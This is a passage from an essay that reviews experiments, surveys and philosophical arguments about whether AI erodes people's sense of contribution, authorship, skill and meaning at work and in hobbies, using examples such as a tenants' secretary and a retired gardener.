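Fear is also a poor measure of what Gans has in mind, because someone who expects to lose her job worries about the rent as well as whether she matters. The same problem affects a survey of information technology employees published in *Frontiers in Public Health* in November 2026. According to SmarterArticles, employees who thought AI might displace them tended to work compulsively and burn out, especially if they found their work meaningful. The model fits the finding that people with more meaning to lose suffered more, but it doesn't explain why they worked harder, as people do when they hope to save their jobs.

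### Slogans by a person or a machine

In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) ran an experiment in which no one's job was at stake. They asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to help with a campaign to get the public to drink more water. Everyone rated the same three slogans, but a randomly chosen half believed a marketing professional had written them, and the other half believed AI software had. Participants said how meaningful they found the task before and after seeing the slogans, and at the end they could suggest a slogan of their own.

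The task lost slightly more meaning for people who thought the slogans came from AI, by 0.07 standard deviations. They were also less likely to suggest a slogan. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* reports that 26 per cent of all participants suggested one, and that the AI label lowered the chance by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13 per cent. Most of this drop in suggestions came from the Dutch participants.

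Gans's model doesn't explain this result, although it seems to predict it. Both groups saw the same three slogans, so one more slogan would have added as much in either case. People who saw the AI label thought the slogans were less creative and less persuasive. By Gans's reasoning, they had a worse fallback and should have felt more needed, but they offered less help.

Perhaps they imagined that the software could produce a thousand more slogans on request, in which case the model might still be right. Or they may have thought that a campaign that left its slogans to software didn't deserve their effort. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Abel and Johnson found the opposite effect in 2025, when people kept at a reading task longer after seeing text labelled as AI-written. So the evidence that AI's mere presence discourages people is still limited.

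### The hobbyists of decomp.dev

Volunteers are a useful case because they have no wage that could rise. If a volunteer values making a difference at 3 and the free time she gives up at 2, she will stop volunteering when she no longer makes a difference, unless she also enjoys the work or the company.

Groups of hobbyists have long rebuilt the source code of commercial video games by working backwards from the finished programs. One game used to take a team years. By October 2026 AI could do much of this work, and on 15 October the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing. 404 Media reported that the site blamed AI for breaking the community side of the hobby.

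Of the cases here, this one fits the model most closely. The useful output survived and probably grew, since people who wanted a game's source code could now get it sooner. But the volunteers had less reason to spend their evenings on it. TechSpot points out that the rebuilt game can be checked automatically against the original, so they could hardly argue that a person would have done it better.

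The hobbyists' case doesn't fit Gans's model perfectly. In the model, a machine can do harm without anyone using it, but hobbyists were using AI heavily, and some may have been delighted with the results. The complaint was also about the community. A team that spends three years on a game has company, shared jokes and the respect of people who know how hard the work is, and its members could lose all of that even if each still felt needed. We also can't infer from one site's closure how many people gave up the hobby.

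### Go and chess

In March 2016, the South Korean Go player Lee Sedol lost four of five games to AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind. When he retired in November 2019, he told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Years later he said he had stopped enjoying the game. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean professional association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring.

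Lee's retirement is a poor fit for Gans's model, though it is often told as a story about AI taking away the point of human effort. Nobody relied on Lee for good Go moves in the way that patients rely on a nurse. By his own account, he lost the chance to be the best, which is a kind of status, and very few players ever had that chance to lose.

Most chess and Go players have kept playing even though machines can beat them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and for many years a program on an ordinary phone has been able to beat anyone. Yet the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022. Professional Go has also continued, and its players study with programs far stronger than they are.

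Gans's distinction helps explain why. People want to play, or to watch two people under pressure, and a stronger program can't supply that. If they wanted only the best possible moves, they would let computers play and read the results. A club player's attributable contribution is a game with her, so the machine doesn't reduce it. When she fails to turn up on Thursday, her opponent still misses that game.

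The survival of chess after computers surpassed human players is encouraging only for activities that resemble games, where people value watching a human struggle. Patients go to a dentist to get a tooth fixed. If most jobs likewise exist because somebody wants the result, we can learn little from chess about what will happen to the people who do them.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians want results, but many also want to understand why the results are true, so their field falls somewhere between dentistry and chess. Machines have also made some of their most striking recent advances in mathematics.

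Experts who have followed these advances still disagree about what to expect next. In November 2026, after a run of AI results in his field, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he felt, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that the solutions to some problems are much harder to find than to check. In December his colleague Lance Fortnow repeated an old prediction that he would not live to see a proof "by man or machine". A young researcher's fallback, in Gans's terms, depends on which of them she believes. If she believes Aaronson, she may decide that the proof will arrive without her, whereas if she believes Fortnow, she has no reason to think a machine will find it first.

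A brilliant colleague can discourage people through the same mechanism that Gans describes for a machine. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston recalled proving a series of theorems in the 1970s about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some advised students to avoid it because Thurston was cleaning it out. He thought plenty of interesting work remained. The others could have gone on proving theorems as before, but they expected him to prove them first.

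Thurston concluded that mathematicians wanted understanding from one another more than a list of proved theorems. When he moved to another subject, he put more effort into explaining his way of thinking, so that other people could find and prove things for themselves.

A mathematician named Hariharan was working on a *formalization*, a version of a proof that a computer can check line by line, when an AI finished it before he did. The Miami Herald reported that he then spent months rewriting the AI's cryptic proof so that people could read it. He gained some real understanding from doing so, but his next project will not be a formalization.

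His change of direction fits the model, since he is leaving a kind of work that a machine can now do. His months of tidying up are harder to reconcile with it, because that job did not exist before the machine. The tidying up was a real contribution, because without it other people could not have followed the proof. How long people will have such work depends on how soon machines learn to write proofs that are pleasant to read.

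## How working with AI affects authorship, skill and motivation

Hariharan still had work to do after an AI finished his proof, but it was no longer the work he had set out to do. Many people who use AI similarly keep a task but hand over some of its steps, and what they lose depends a good deal on which steps they hand over.

Suppose the secretary of a tenants' association wants the council to repair a damp block of flats. She decides what to ask for and which residents' stories would support it. Then she drafts a report, judges whether it is accurate and fair, corrects the wording and signs her name. A chatbot could take over any of these steps. The council might repair the flats either way, but if the chatbot did some of the work, the report might feel less like hers, she might learn less from it, and she might be less keen to write the next one.

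### Choosing the goal

Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested what happens when people hand the early steps of writing to AI. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT on a second day. For the second story, they randomly assigned the students to three groups. In one group, ChatGPT produced the idea, outline, draft and edits, and students could only accept or reject what it wrote. In another, students worked out the idea and outline alone, then left the drafting and editing to ChatGPT. In the third, students shared every step with ChatGPT.

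All three groups took about the same time, but the students who could only approve were the least satisfied. On a seven-point scale, they rated the process's flexibility 5.10 on the first day and 4.31 on the second. In essays about the experience, they expressed less pride in their stories and less sense of partnership with the AI than the other students did. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". The other two groups were about equally proud, even though one of them had left the whole draft to ChatGPT. So people can apparently hand over most of the writing and still be proud of a story, provided they had a real say in what it was about.

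The evidence about authorship is weaker than the students' remarks suggest. When a language model sorted the essays by theme, the groups did not clearly differ in how often students complained of losing authorship or their own voice. The difference in pride also narrowly failed the stricter test that researchers use when they compare ten themes at once. And the researchers told the approving group not to offer any ideas, which was artificial because most people using a chatbot would have offered some.

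Hosanagar and Ahn used ChatGPT 3.5, which was very old by the time they published. They expect the differences in satisfaction to persist as models improve, because they think people want to exercise judgment however good the machine is. They may be right, but a student might be happier approving a brilliant story than a flat one.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale of similarity in meaning, where identical stories would score 1, stories written without AI averaged 0.65 and those by the approving group averaged 0.78. The two groups that kept a say in the idea scored in between. Students who did well on a test of verbal creativity had written better stories than the others on the first day, but with AI their advantage disappeared. Which student had written a story therefore mattered less to a reader. Similarly, if the tenants' secretary asks a chatbot for a report about damp and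 leaves the rest to it, the council could get much the same report as anyone else in the building would have sent.

### Drafting

Drafting is slow, but many people learn a trade by doing it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured how much people learn when AI can do the work for them. According to InfoQ (2026), the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers, who had to use a programming library none of them knew. They had 35 minutes for two coding tasks. Some worked alone, while others had an AI assistant that could see their code and, according to Anthropic, write the correct answer whenever they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

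The engineers with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. The largest gap was on questions about debugging (finding out why code doesn't work). The engineers with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who left all the coding to the AI saved some time but learned less.

Other experiments suggest that the harm comes from having AI do the work rather than from having it available. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them. In one, a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain went mainly to people who had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had asked it to write text lost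 their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 people, AI help improved performance at the time but worsened it afterwards, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. People in all these studies chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, in their example, is not disempowered. By that standard, an engineer could probably give up typing code without much harm, but engineers still need to be able to debug for now, so they can tell whether the AI's code is right.

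Drafting can also be the interesting part of the work. *Configuration Work* (Alcaras and Ricci, 2025) is a seven-month study of eight master's students in Paris who used chatbots in internships, research and other professional work. Constance, an economics student, came to use AI for all her coding. When she was learning to code without it, she said, every success "felt like a real event". Now she was pleased with the results but felt she was "just an interface for code that's already been written". Another student, Guillaume, said his routine tasks had not been boring until he started giving them to a chatbot.

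Alcaras and Ricci call this *desaturation*. Tasks that used to feel different all become asking, copying, pasting and checking, and the person leaves less of a mark on the result. Eight students at an elite university are a tiny sample, and many of their other complaints were about mistakes that newer models make less often. But better models would not address Constance's complaint, which was about code that worked.

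### Working alone again

Few people use AI for everything, so it matters how they feel when they go back to working without it. Wu and colleagues studied this in four experiments with more than 3,500 people in total, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Participants did an office task, such as writing a performance review or an email, with or without AI. Then they did a different task without AI.

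*Research*, the researchers' summary on the American Association for Physician Leadership's website, reports that AI improved people's work on the first task. Reviews written with it, for example, were longer and more analytical. But when people who had used it moved on to the second task, their intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake) fell by 11 per cent on average and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. Motivation and boredom hardly changed among people who worked alone on both tasks.

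A loss of control can't fully explain this. People felt less in control while the AI was helping, but their sense of control returned as soon as they worked alone, and their interest didn't. The researchers think AI takes away the hardest part of a task, which is often the absorbing part. It is less clear why this would make people lose interest in a later task that they do entirely by themselves. Perhaps people who have just watched an AI write a review in seconds find the next task slow, much as the students Deci had paid lost interest in his puzzle when the payments stopped.

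In the experiments, people were more bored by the next task after working with AI. This finding is narrower than the claim by Braun (2025), in the Fortune article *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, that AI makes employees bored with their jobs. The effect might wear off within hours, or it might build up over years of switching back and forth.

### Judging

If a chatbot drafts the report, the tenants' secretary still has to check it. Checking is tiring, and AI produces a great deal to check, as Anthropic's employees have found. The students in Paris found that they wrote faster but had far more to read, and several doubted they could stay that vigilant for long.

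One way they coped was to give the AI work outside their own field, where they knew less and so had lower standards. Constance, for example, didn't mind whether her code was elegant as long as it ran. This saves effort, but it means people check the AI's work less carefully in fields where they are also less able to notice mistakes.

The students also learned something about their work by trying to hand it over to AI. Camille, who was training as a lawyer, had expected a chatbot to be good at law because law relies on logic. She found that it lost track of long arguments, and concluded that even simple legal tasks contained "hidden complexity". Its failures made her own judgment easier to see, at least for a while, but better models may take away that reassurance.

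Some people also hand over moral judgment. Suppose the secretary wants to name the caretaker who ignored the residents' complaints, but wonders whether that would be fair. She is still making the decision if she asks a chatbot for the arguments on both sides, but not if she asks it what the right thing to do is and simply follows its answer.

Sharma and colleagues looked for cases like this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They had Claude itself rate each relevant conversation for signs of three problems, on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. The conversation might leave users with false beliefs, users might rely on the AI to judge right and wrong, or they might let it make decisions that ought to reflect their own values. The third group included people who repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and then apparently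 sent the AI's messages word for word.

Severe cases of each of the three problems were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. People are much more likely to hand over judgment about their private lives than about their code. When moderate cases are included, the share was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent in those about health or society, but below 1 per cent in software development, which made up some 40 per cent of all use.

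These are signs of risk, and most of these users may have been happy with what they did. The researchers found clear evidence in about one conversation in 5,500 that the user had acted against their own values. One user who regretted sending a message the AI had written said "it wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, since people who regret a message seldom tell the chatbot. The ratings are also rough. Claude's were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

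In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe signs of these problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. People in France and Japan would pay to make a decision themselves rather than leave it to a crude computer program, but someone heartbroken late at night may welcome a patient adviser who seems to know what to do. Sharma and colleagues say that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer, or that people may just be judging conversations before they experience the results. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings could encourage people to hand over more decisions than they would want to on reflection.

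### Finishing and taking the credit

When AI does the middle of a task, the person is often left with the end. In Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, students using AI spent 69 per cent less time drafting than they had without it the day before, but more time editing. Some of the change may have come from practice, since everyone wrote without AI first.

Finishing something can give people a strong sense of having made it, as it did for people who assembled IKEA boxes. But those people had done all the work except making the parts. Some students who only approved ChatGPT's stories were "far from proud" of the result, even though they had in a sense finished them. Correcting another writer's sentences may not be enough to give people a sense of having made the work, especially if that writer also chose the subject.

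When people put their name to work they did with AI, others may wonder how much of it they did themselves. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, asked eight software and data specialists, eight restaurant workers and eight doctors how they expected AI to change their jobs. Half the doctors thought they would get less credit. One said that doctors earn respect by remembering details about a patient that their colleagues have missed. If an AI reminds every doctor of the same details, patients will benefit but no doctor will stand out, because "we all remember the same thing". The creative students in the writing experiment lost their advantage in a similar way.

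By contrast, all eight restaurant workers thought people would look up to them more for being able to work with AI, though half also expected less recognition at work because they would be competing with it. Six of the eight specialists thought they would still get credit for their work. Some of them reasoned that everyone would be using AI, so nobody could look down on anyone else for it.

These were guesses, since Ghosh and colleagues interviewed people in early 2024 and asked them to imagine an AI of their own choice. Only the specialists used AI every day. The interviews are more useful as a record of what people feared losing than as a forecast. Few of the doctors feared for their jobs, but several feared that others would no longer see their skill.

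### Which tasks people would lose

AI's effect on a whole job depends largely on whether it takes the dull parts or the enjoyable ones. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues asked 202 American workers to rate tasks from their own occupations, 171 in all, on qualities such as whether the task needed new ideas, made them happy or left them free to decide how to do it. They also asked 197 developers how an AI that helped with the same tasks should behave. The developers tended to favour polite systems, while the workers wanted straightforward ones.

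Ranjit and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o, play the part of workers in other occupations and rate 10,131 tasks. Among the tasks that people do mainly on computers, they compared 3,179 that AI was likely to affect with 2,349 that it was not. The tasks AI was likely to affect, such as an art director's first layouts, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. The others, such as a teacher's talks with a troubled student, involved more contact with people, including building relationships and noticing how someone feels. If these ratings are right, AI is more likely to take over creative work and leave people the drudgery, which is the opposite of what is usually hoped.

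The finding depends heavily on ratings from GPT-4o, which has no first-hand experience of these jobs. It may have rated art directors' tasks as creative because people generally say that art directors are creative. Ranjit and colleagues checked how well its ratings agreed with the workers'. Adding the model's ratings to the human ones raised agreement from 0.63 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. But when they shuffled the model's ratings so they no longer matched the tasks, adding them still produced almost three-quarters of that increase.

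More reassuringly, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the workers' own ratings, and every difference except the one in creativity remained, six of the seven in all. This gives reasonable support to the claim that AI threatens tasks people enjoy and do in their own way, but much less to the claim that it threatens the most creative ones. The differences are also modest, since the researchers counted any above a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

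Their measure of which tasks AI is likely to affect also has problems. It uses an index that matches tasks with patents for AI inventions, and it counts a task as exposed if it ranks in the top quarter. A patent shows that somebody has invented a method and thinks it worth protecting, but not that the method works well or that any employer uses it. The index may also miss much of what AI now does, because a general chatbot can do many tasks that nobody has patented a special method for.

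*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) used the same 202 workers and 171 tasks to study which tasks people would like to hand over to AI. The workers rated how pointless each task felt using five statements based on the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", such as that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it. When a task's pointlessness rating was one standard deviation higher, workers' desire to have AI do it was about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale. They also expected AI to need less help from them with the tasks that felt more pointless. Processing loan applications was among the tasks that felt most pointless, and planning fundraising events was among the least.

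This finding is much more encouraging, but the two studies are compatible, because one is about which tasks workers want to give up and the other is about what inventors have been working on. Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, suppliers and technical teams usually decide which tasks to automate, often to save money. A worker who gladly gives up the loan forms might find that the company has also automated the event planning.

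Even a worker who could choose which tasks to give to AI might not enjoy the result. Ghosh and colleagues cite research by Waardenburg on a customer service department where AI took over the simplest enquiries. Staff found more meaning in giving emotional support to callers, but they missed the easy tasks, which had let them rest between the hard ones. For some of the Paris students, dull work took up more time. Agnès, a researcher, found that because AI made reviewing the literature easier, she was spending too much time on it and not enough on thinking.

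In *Why Is Everyone In Tech So Sad?* (Horwath, 2026), Aaron Horwath, who manages AI operations at a creative technology company, describes a man on a train who spent half an hour on the phone talking about profit margins in a monotone, then took out some pink wool and brightened up. The man was knitting a hat for his niece because he wanted "to do something", though he presumably knew a machine could have made it. One knitter proves very little, but he had found a task in which he did every step himself and somebody would wear the result.

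### People who could not have made it before

The studies so far mostly compare people who use AI with people who could have done the work without it. Someone who could not have done it at all is in a different position. The tenants' secretary, for example, has never written a line of code. With AI she could make a website where residents upload photographs of the damp in their flats, so that the council could see how far it had spread. She would have learned very little by the standard of the junior engineers, because she wouldn't have written any of the code, but she would have made a website that nobody else was going to make.

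Her attributable contribution could therefore be large even though the AI did nearly all the work of making it, because without her the AI would have had no information about the residents' needs. She noticed the problem, knew whom to ask and cared enough to spend her evenings on it. A professional developer who uses AI for half her code may write a far larger share herself and still feel less needed if the client could now do without her.

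AI can also give people the confidence to start. Constance was intimidated by programming, and the chatbot's patience helped her keep going. Charlotte, another of the Paris students, used one to prepare scripts for phone calls in English, her second language. She rarely looked at them, but having them made her feel calmer. Constance thought AI had greatly expanded what economists could do, but wondered whether they would use it to answer better questions or just to impress people with fancier methods. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), many developers welcomed the chance to widen their skills faster, though many also worried about relying on AI too much or having gaps in their knowledge.

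Beginners may also lose less of their sense that the work is theirs. In an experiment reported in *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (He, 2026), 162 people made music with AI tools that did a small, medium or large part of the work. The more the tools did, the less people felt that the music was their own and that they had controlled making it, and the effect was stronger among experienced musicians than among novices. An expert can hear the choices she would normally have made herself, whereas a novice may not know there were choices to make. Everyone in the experiment used AI, so it can't show how novices who make a song this way feel compared with those who never make one, which is the real alternative for many amateurs.

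A song is a contribution only if somebody else values it. If millions of people can make songs in an afternoon, most of those songs will have very few listeners, and their makers may have to be content with the pleasure of authorship. Tools made for a particular group are more likely to be valued, because the group is small and its needs are unusual. For example, a website about one apartment building can be useful to its residents if no other website covers that building.

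Amateurs can also take work from professionals. The association might once have paid a local web designer a few hundred pounds, and he would have known the residents needed him. Now the secretary meets some of that need. That could still be an improvement, since far more people have a problem worth solving than know how to program.

The AI has taken over all of the secretary's part except noticing the problem and deciding to do something about it, and it is unclear how long she would keep that role. Some AI agents can already browse the web and send emails without waiting for instructions. If every resident had an assistant that spotted the damp and wrote to the council by itself, the residents would no longer need her or her website.

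## Whether a contribution still matters when nobody needs it

The tenants' secretary could keep her website going even after every resident's AI assistant is able to report damp by itself. Some people would see no point in it. Others would say the point was always her enjoyment of it, or that she should be glad to have her evenings back. These people disagree about whether her life would be missing anything of value, and surveys can only indicate how she is likely to feel.

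A simpler case makes their arguments easier to compare. A retired bus driver tends a small public garden where people eat their lunch. He chose the plants and weeds the beds three mornings a week. Then the council buys a robot that would grow healthier flowers with less water. He wants to carry on, so the council keeps the robot in a shed until he stops.

### The redundancy argument

We can set out the worry about his gardening in four steps:

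1. An activity gives meaning to someone's life only if it makes a difference to something that matters.
2. If an AI would otherwise have done the same thing as well or better, the person makes no difference by doing it.
3. Plentiful and capable AI would do almost everything as well or better.
4. So plentiful and capable AI would remove the meaning that people get from almost everything they do.

If the gardener stopped working, the robot in the shed would take over and people would have better flowers. Compared with what would happen otherwise, he is making the garden slightly worse.

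The first step is too strong as stated. A woman who spends years learning to understand Bach may change nothing outside her own head, but it would be odd to call those years meaningless. A more cautious version is that making a difference is one source of meaning among several, and that AI would remove that source.

The definition of "meaning" also matters. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), the economist Daniel Susskind notes that writers use the word inconsistently, for a sense of purpose, self-fulfilment or direction in life. If meaning is only a feeling, AI need not remove it, since people can feel useful when they aren't. The argument is therefore worrying only if the illusion of being useful is not enough. One of the wealthy charity volunteers in Ostrander's study was quite content with that illusion.

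### Doing something and feeling that one has done it

The best-known argument that the feeling of contributing is not enough comes from a thought experiment. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. You would float in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulated your brain to make you believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You would choose your experiences in advance, but once inside you would not know they were false. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and not merely feel as if we were doing them.

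In the tank, the gardener could experience growing prize roses for admiring crowds. If he still prefers his real garden, with its greenfly and a few people eating sandwiches, he must care about something besides how his life feels to him.

Most people say they would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. When Weijers (2013) put Nozick's question to 79 students in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 84 per cent chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports 71 per cent for a later study that used a shorter version of the question.

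But they may just dislike upheaval. To test this, de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked people to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along. If reality mattered greatly to them, they should have wanted to leave. Only three out of 24 did when the life outside was a prisoner's, which is hardly surprising. But 59 per cent chose to stay even when told only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew. De Brigard attributes this to *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for things to remain as they are. Another explanation is that anyone who leaves the machine loses all the people she thought she knew.

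Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality. In an early version of this test, 75 of 124 students thought Boris should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that the fairest version of the thought experiment gives no strong evidence either way. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019) suggests that professional philosophers may be no better at answering consistently.

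*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists other suspected distortions, such as a fear that the machine would break down, or reluctance to give up responsibility for loved ones. That reluctance makes it harder for philosophers to test whether pleasure is all that matters, but for anyone studying contribution it is the most interesting reason to refuse. A mother who won't plug in because her children rely on her wants to be there for them, however pleasant the machine would be.

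The thought experiment gives modest support to the idea that people want to act on the real world. It gives much less support to the redundancy argument, because the gardener isn't in a tank. He grew real roses, and he can know that he did while also knowing about the robot.

### When somebody else would have done it

The second step of the argument depends on what counts as making a difference. Suppose a lifeguard pulls a drowning child out of a pool while a second lifeguard, just as strong a swimmer, is about to dive in. The child would have lived either way, yet the first lifeguard saved her, and her parents will thank him. People can bring about a good result, and deserve credit for it, even if someone else was ready to do so. A nurse in Gans's model who feels that she no longer makes a difference may therefore have healed her patient even if she is right that the patient would have recovered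 without her.

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman says he grew up thinking that a discovery was one of the best things a life could contain, and he feared that AI would use up all the discoveries. He now rejects that view. If we learned that an alien had found penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, he writes, we wouldn't think any less of Fleming's life, because it was Fleming who relieved people's suffering. This is a good reason to care less about being first. It doesn't show that being replaceable is harmless, because the alien kept its penicillin to itself. The robot in the shed is more like an alien who had already brought plenty of penicillin to Earth and was holding it back until Fleming finished his work.

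Credit also has limits. If the second lifeguard had been nearer and faster, and the first had pushed past him to have the rescue for himself, we would think the first vain and possibly dangerous. The same goes for a surgeon who insists on operating when a machine would kill fewer patients. The gardener risks only some black spot on the roses, so he can reasonably carry on if the people who use the garden don't mind.

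The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm worry that using machines at work can make what people do less of an achievement. They judge an achievement by how valuable the result is, how far the person brought it about by something other than luck, how much effort or other commitment it took, and whether the person did it voluntarily. Automation can weaken the first three. A warehouse worker who follows an algorithm's route does no planning, and a technician who maintains a machine contributes less directly to what it produces. Danaher and Nyholm call the result an *achievement gap*, in which there may be nobody to praise when a machine produces a good result. Philosophers had already noticed the reverse problem, that there may be nobody to blame when an autonomous machine causes harm.

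As long as the robot stays in the shed, the gardener does fairly well by these tests. People like the garden, he produced it by his own skill, it takes him three mornings a week, and nobody makes him do it. If he only oiled the robot, or planted bulbs where it told him to, he would have much less to be proud of. But Danaher and Nyholm accept that people can't earn extra praise by making a job harder for no reason, and a critic could say the gardener does this by weeding by hand while the robot sits idle.

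Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that Danaher and Nyholm's thesis is ambiguous between a weak and a strong version. The weak version holds only that automation may create achievement gaps. Such gaps need not leave people with less to achieve overall, if they can find achievement elsewhere. Danaher and Nyholm themselves suggest that workers might take more pride in what a team produces, or add hand carving to machine-built furniture. They doubt that pride in the team would satisfy someone with a very marginal job, but they are more hopeful about the carving, which could combine machine efficiency with human creativity.

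### Living beside something stronger

Some people mind being outclassed even if they can still achieve things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, discussed this in a series of essays on *fun theory*, which asks what would make life worth living once its serious problems were solved. One of them, *Amputation of Destiny*, is about the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Superintelligent machines called Minds run it, and its people have whatever they want and live in perfect health for about 400 years. The one desire they can't satisfy at home is "the urge not to feel useless", so the Culture sends missions to improve less fortunate civilisations.

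Yudkowsky complains that the Minds have taken over as the main characters. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's first Narnia book. Four children join a war against the White Witch, but Aslan musters the army and defeats her, so it is hard to see why he needed them. The missions don't solve this problem, because the Minds could do them better and faster. And if helping victims were all that gave life a point, life would have no point once the last victim was safe. He is also dissatisfied with the Culture's very complicated games, which have no lasting consequences for the players' lives.

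Yudkowsky asks readers whether they would prefer to live without any Minds if they could keep the same health, wealth and freedom, and he expects many to say yes. An imaginary critic answers that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the wealth, and Yudkowsky replies that the critic has admitted the Minds are a necessary evil. His reply is fair, but it shows only that living beside the Minds has some drawback, which might be small compared with 400 years of health. One reader commented that the Culture's people also need the Minds to protect them from anyone who wants to seize power.

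The question also mixes up two complaints, and Yudkowsky's phrase "main character" covers both. If a brilliant young gardener took over the park in the next street, the bus driver might envy her, but his own garden would still go to weeds without him. The robot could take over his garden too. Someone who objects to the gardener wants status, while someone who objects only to the robot wants other people to need him.

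He would object to the council's kindness, since he thinks "cute little roles" that a Mind could do better are no substitute for a real one. He suggests more drastic changes. Superintelligent machines could stay out of the places where people make their lives, new people could have different emotions, or people could gradually become as capable as the Minds. Under the first, the garden would have no robot, so the roses would suffer if the driver fell ill. The driver would have his role back, but only because the council had agreed to accept that risk.

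### Good enough, or just playing

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that it is a mistake to think tasks become meaningless because an AI could do them better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to trouble them. Amodei enjoys video games and cycling up mountains, and doesn't mind that others are much better at both. Lederman quotes his further point that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless.

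This is a good answer to people who want to be the best, but a weaker one to people who want others to need them. An average dentist in a small town isn't troubled by the world's best dentist, partly because that dentist is busy somewhere else, whereas software can be in every town at once. The average dentist would lose the patients who made her skill useful, unless computing power stays scarce, as Restrepo assumes it will for some kinds of work. Amodei's examples are also all pastimes, which nobody else relied on him to do.

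Perhaps pastimes are enough. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that they would be the whole of life in a perfect world. He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts rules against carrying it there by hand so that she can play. Suits reasoned that if machines could satisfy every need instantly, every obstacle would be unnecessary, and anyone who did anything difficult would be playing a game. A man could still build a house with his own hands, but he would be playing a game, just as a golfer does.

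The definition covers more than sport. Lederman, who prefers to call these activities *artificial projects*, includes the race to the South Pole. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher draws on Suits to argue that people should willingly give up their place in the economy and look for skill, friendship and adventure in games and virtual worlds. People still play chess and Go even though machines now beat the best human players.

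Games offer agency, and they let people achieve things, since winning at chess takes talent and years of practice. But a game between friends usually matters only to the people in it, and playing it doesn't help to cure malaria. Scripter (2026) notes in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that even Danaher worries that AI could cut people off from moral and intellectual goods.

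Suits had doubts. Near the end of his book the Grasshopper, who has been defending this utopia, has a vision in which its inhabitants discover that they are only playing and decide that such lives are hardly worth living. So they persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses made by computers and that old scientific problems need solving again, and finally they ban the computers. Suits does not say they are right, but he evidently thought many people would not be happy with a game once they knew it was only a game.

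The gardener could treat his work as a game in which he tries to grow roses without a robot. He would still get exercise, skill and something to think about in winter. But the garden is public. If the people who eat lunch there would rather have the robot's flowers, he is putting his game ahead of their enjoyment, and he ought to grow his roses on an allotment instead.

### Purposes that come from other people

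Another possibility is that the people eating lunch want him. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how people could have purposes in a world where machines meet every practical need. They can set themselves a goal, such as climbing a mountain on foot, or someone else can give them one. If a friend wants you to do something by your own efforts, you can't satisfy her by sending a machine.

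A purpose of this second kind has an advantage over a game because someone besides the player cares how it turns out. Sometimes it would be a trick, with two people agreeing to want things from each other just to keep busy. But a grandmother who asks for a drawing by her grandson wants his in particular, and a better one by someone else would be no use to her. Similarly, the people at lunch might like knowing that a man from the neighbourhood grew the roses. If they do, then by their standard the robot can't tend the garden as well as he does, and the third step of the redundancy argument fails in this case. If they are only pretending to be kind, he has only the illusion of a contribution, as he would in the experience machine.

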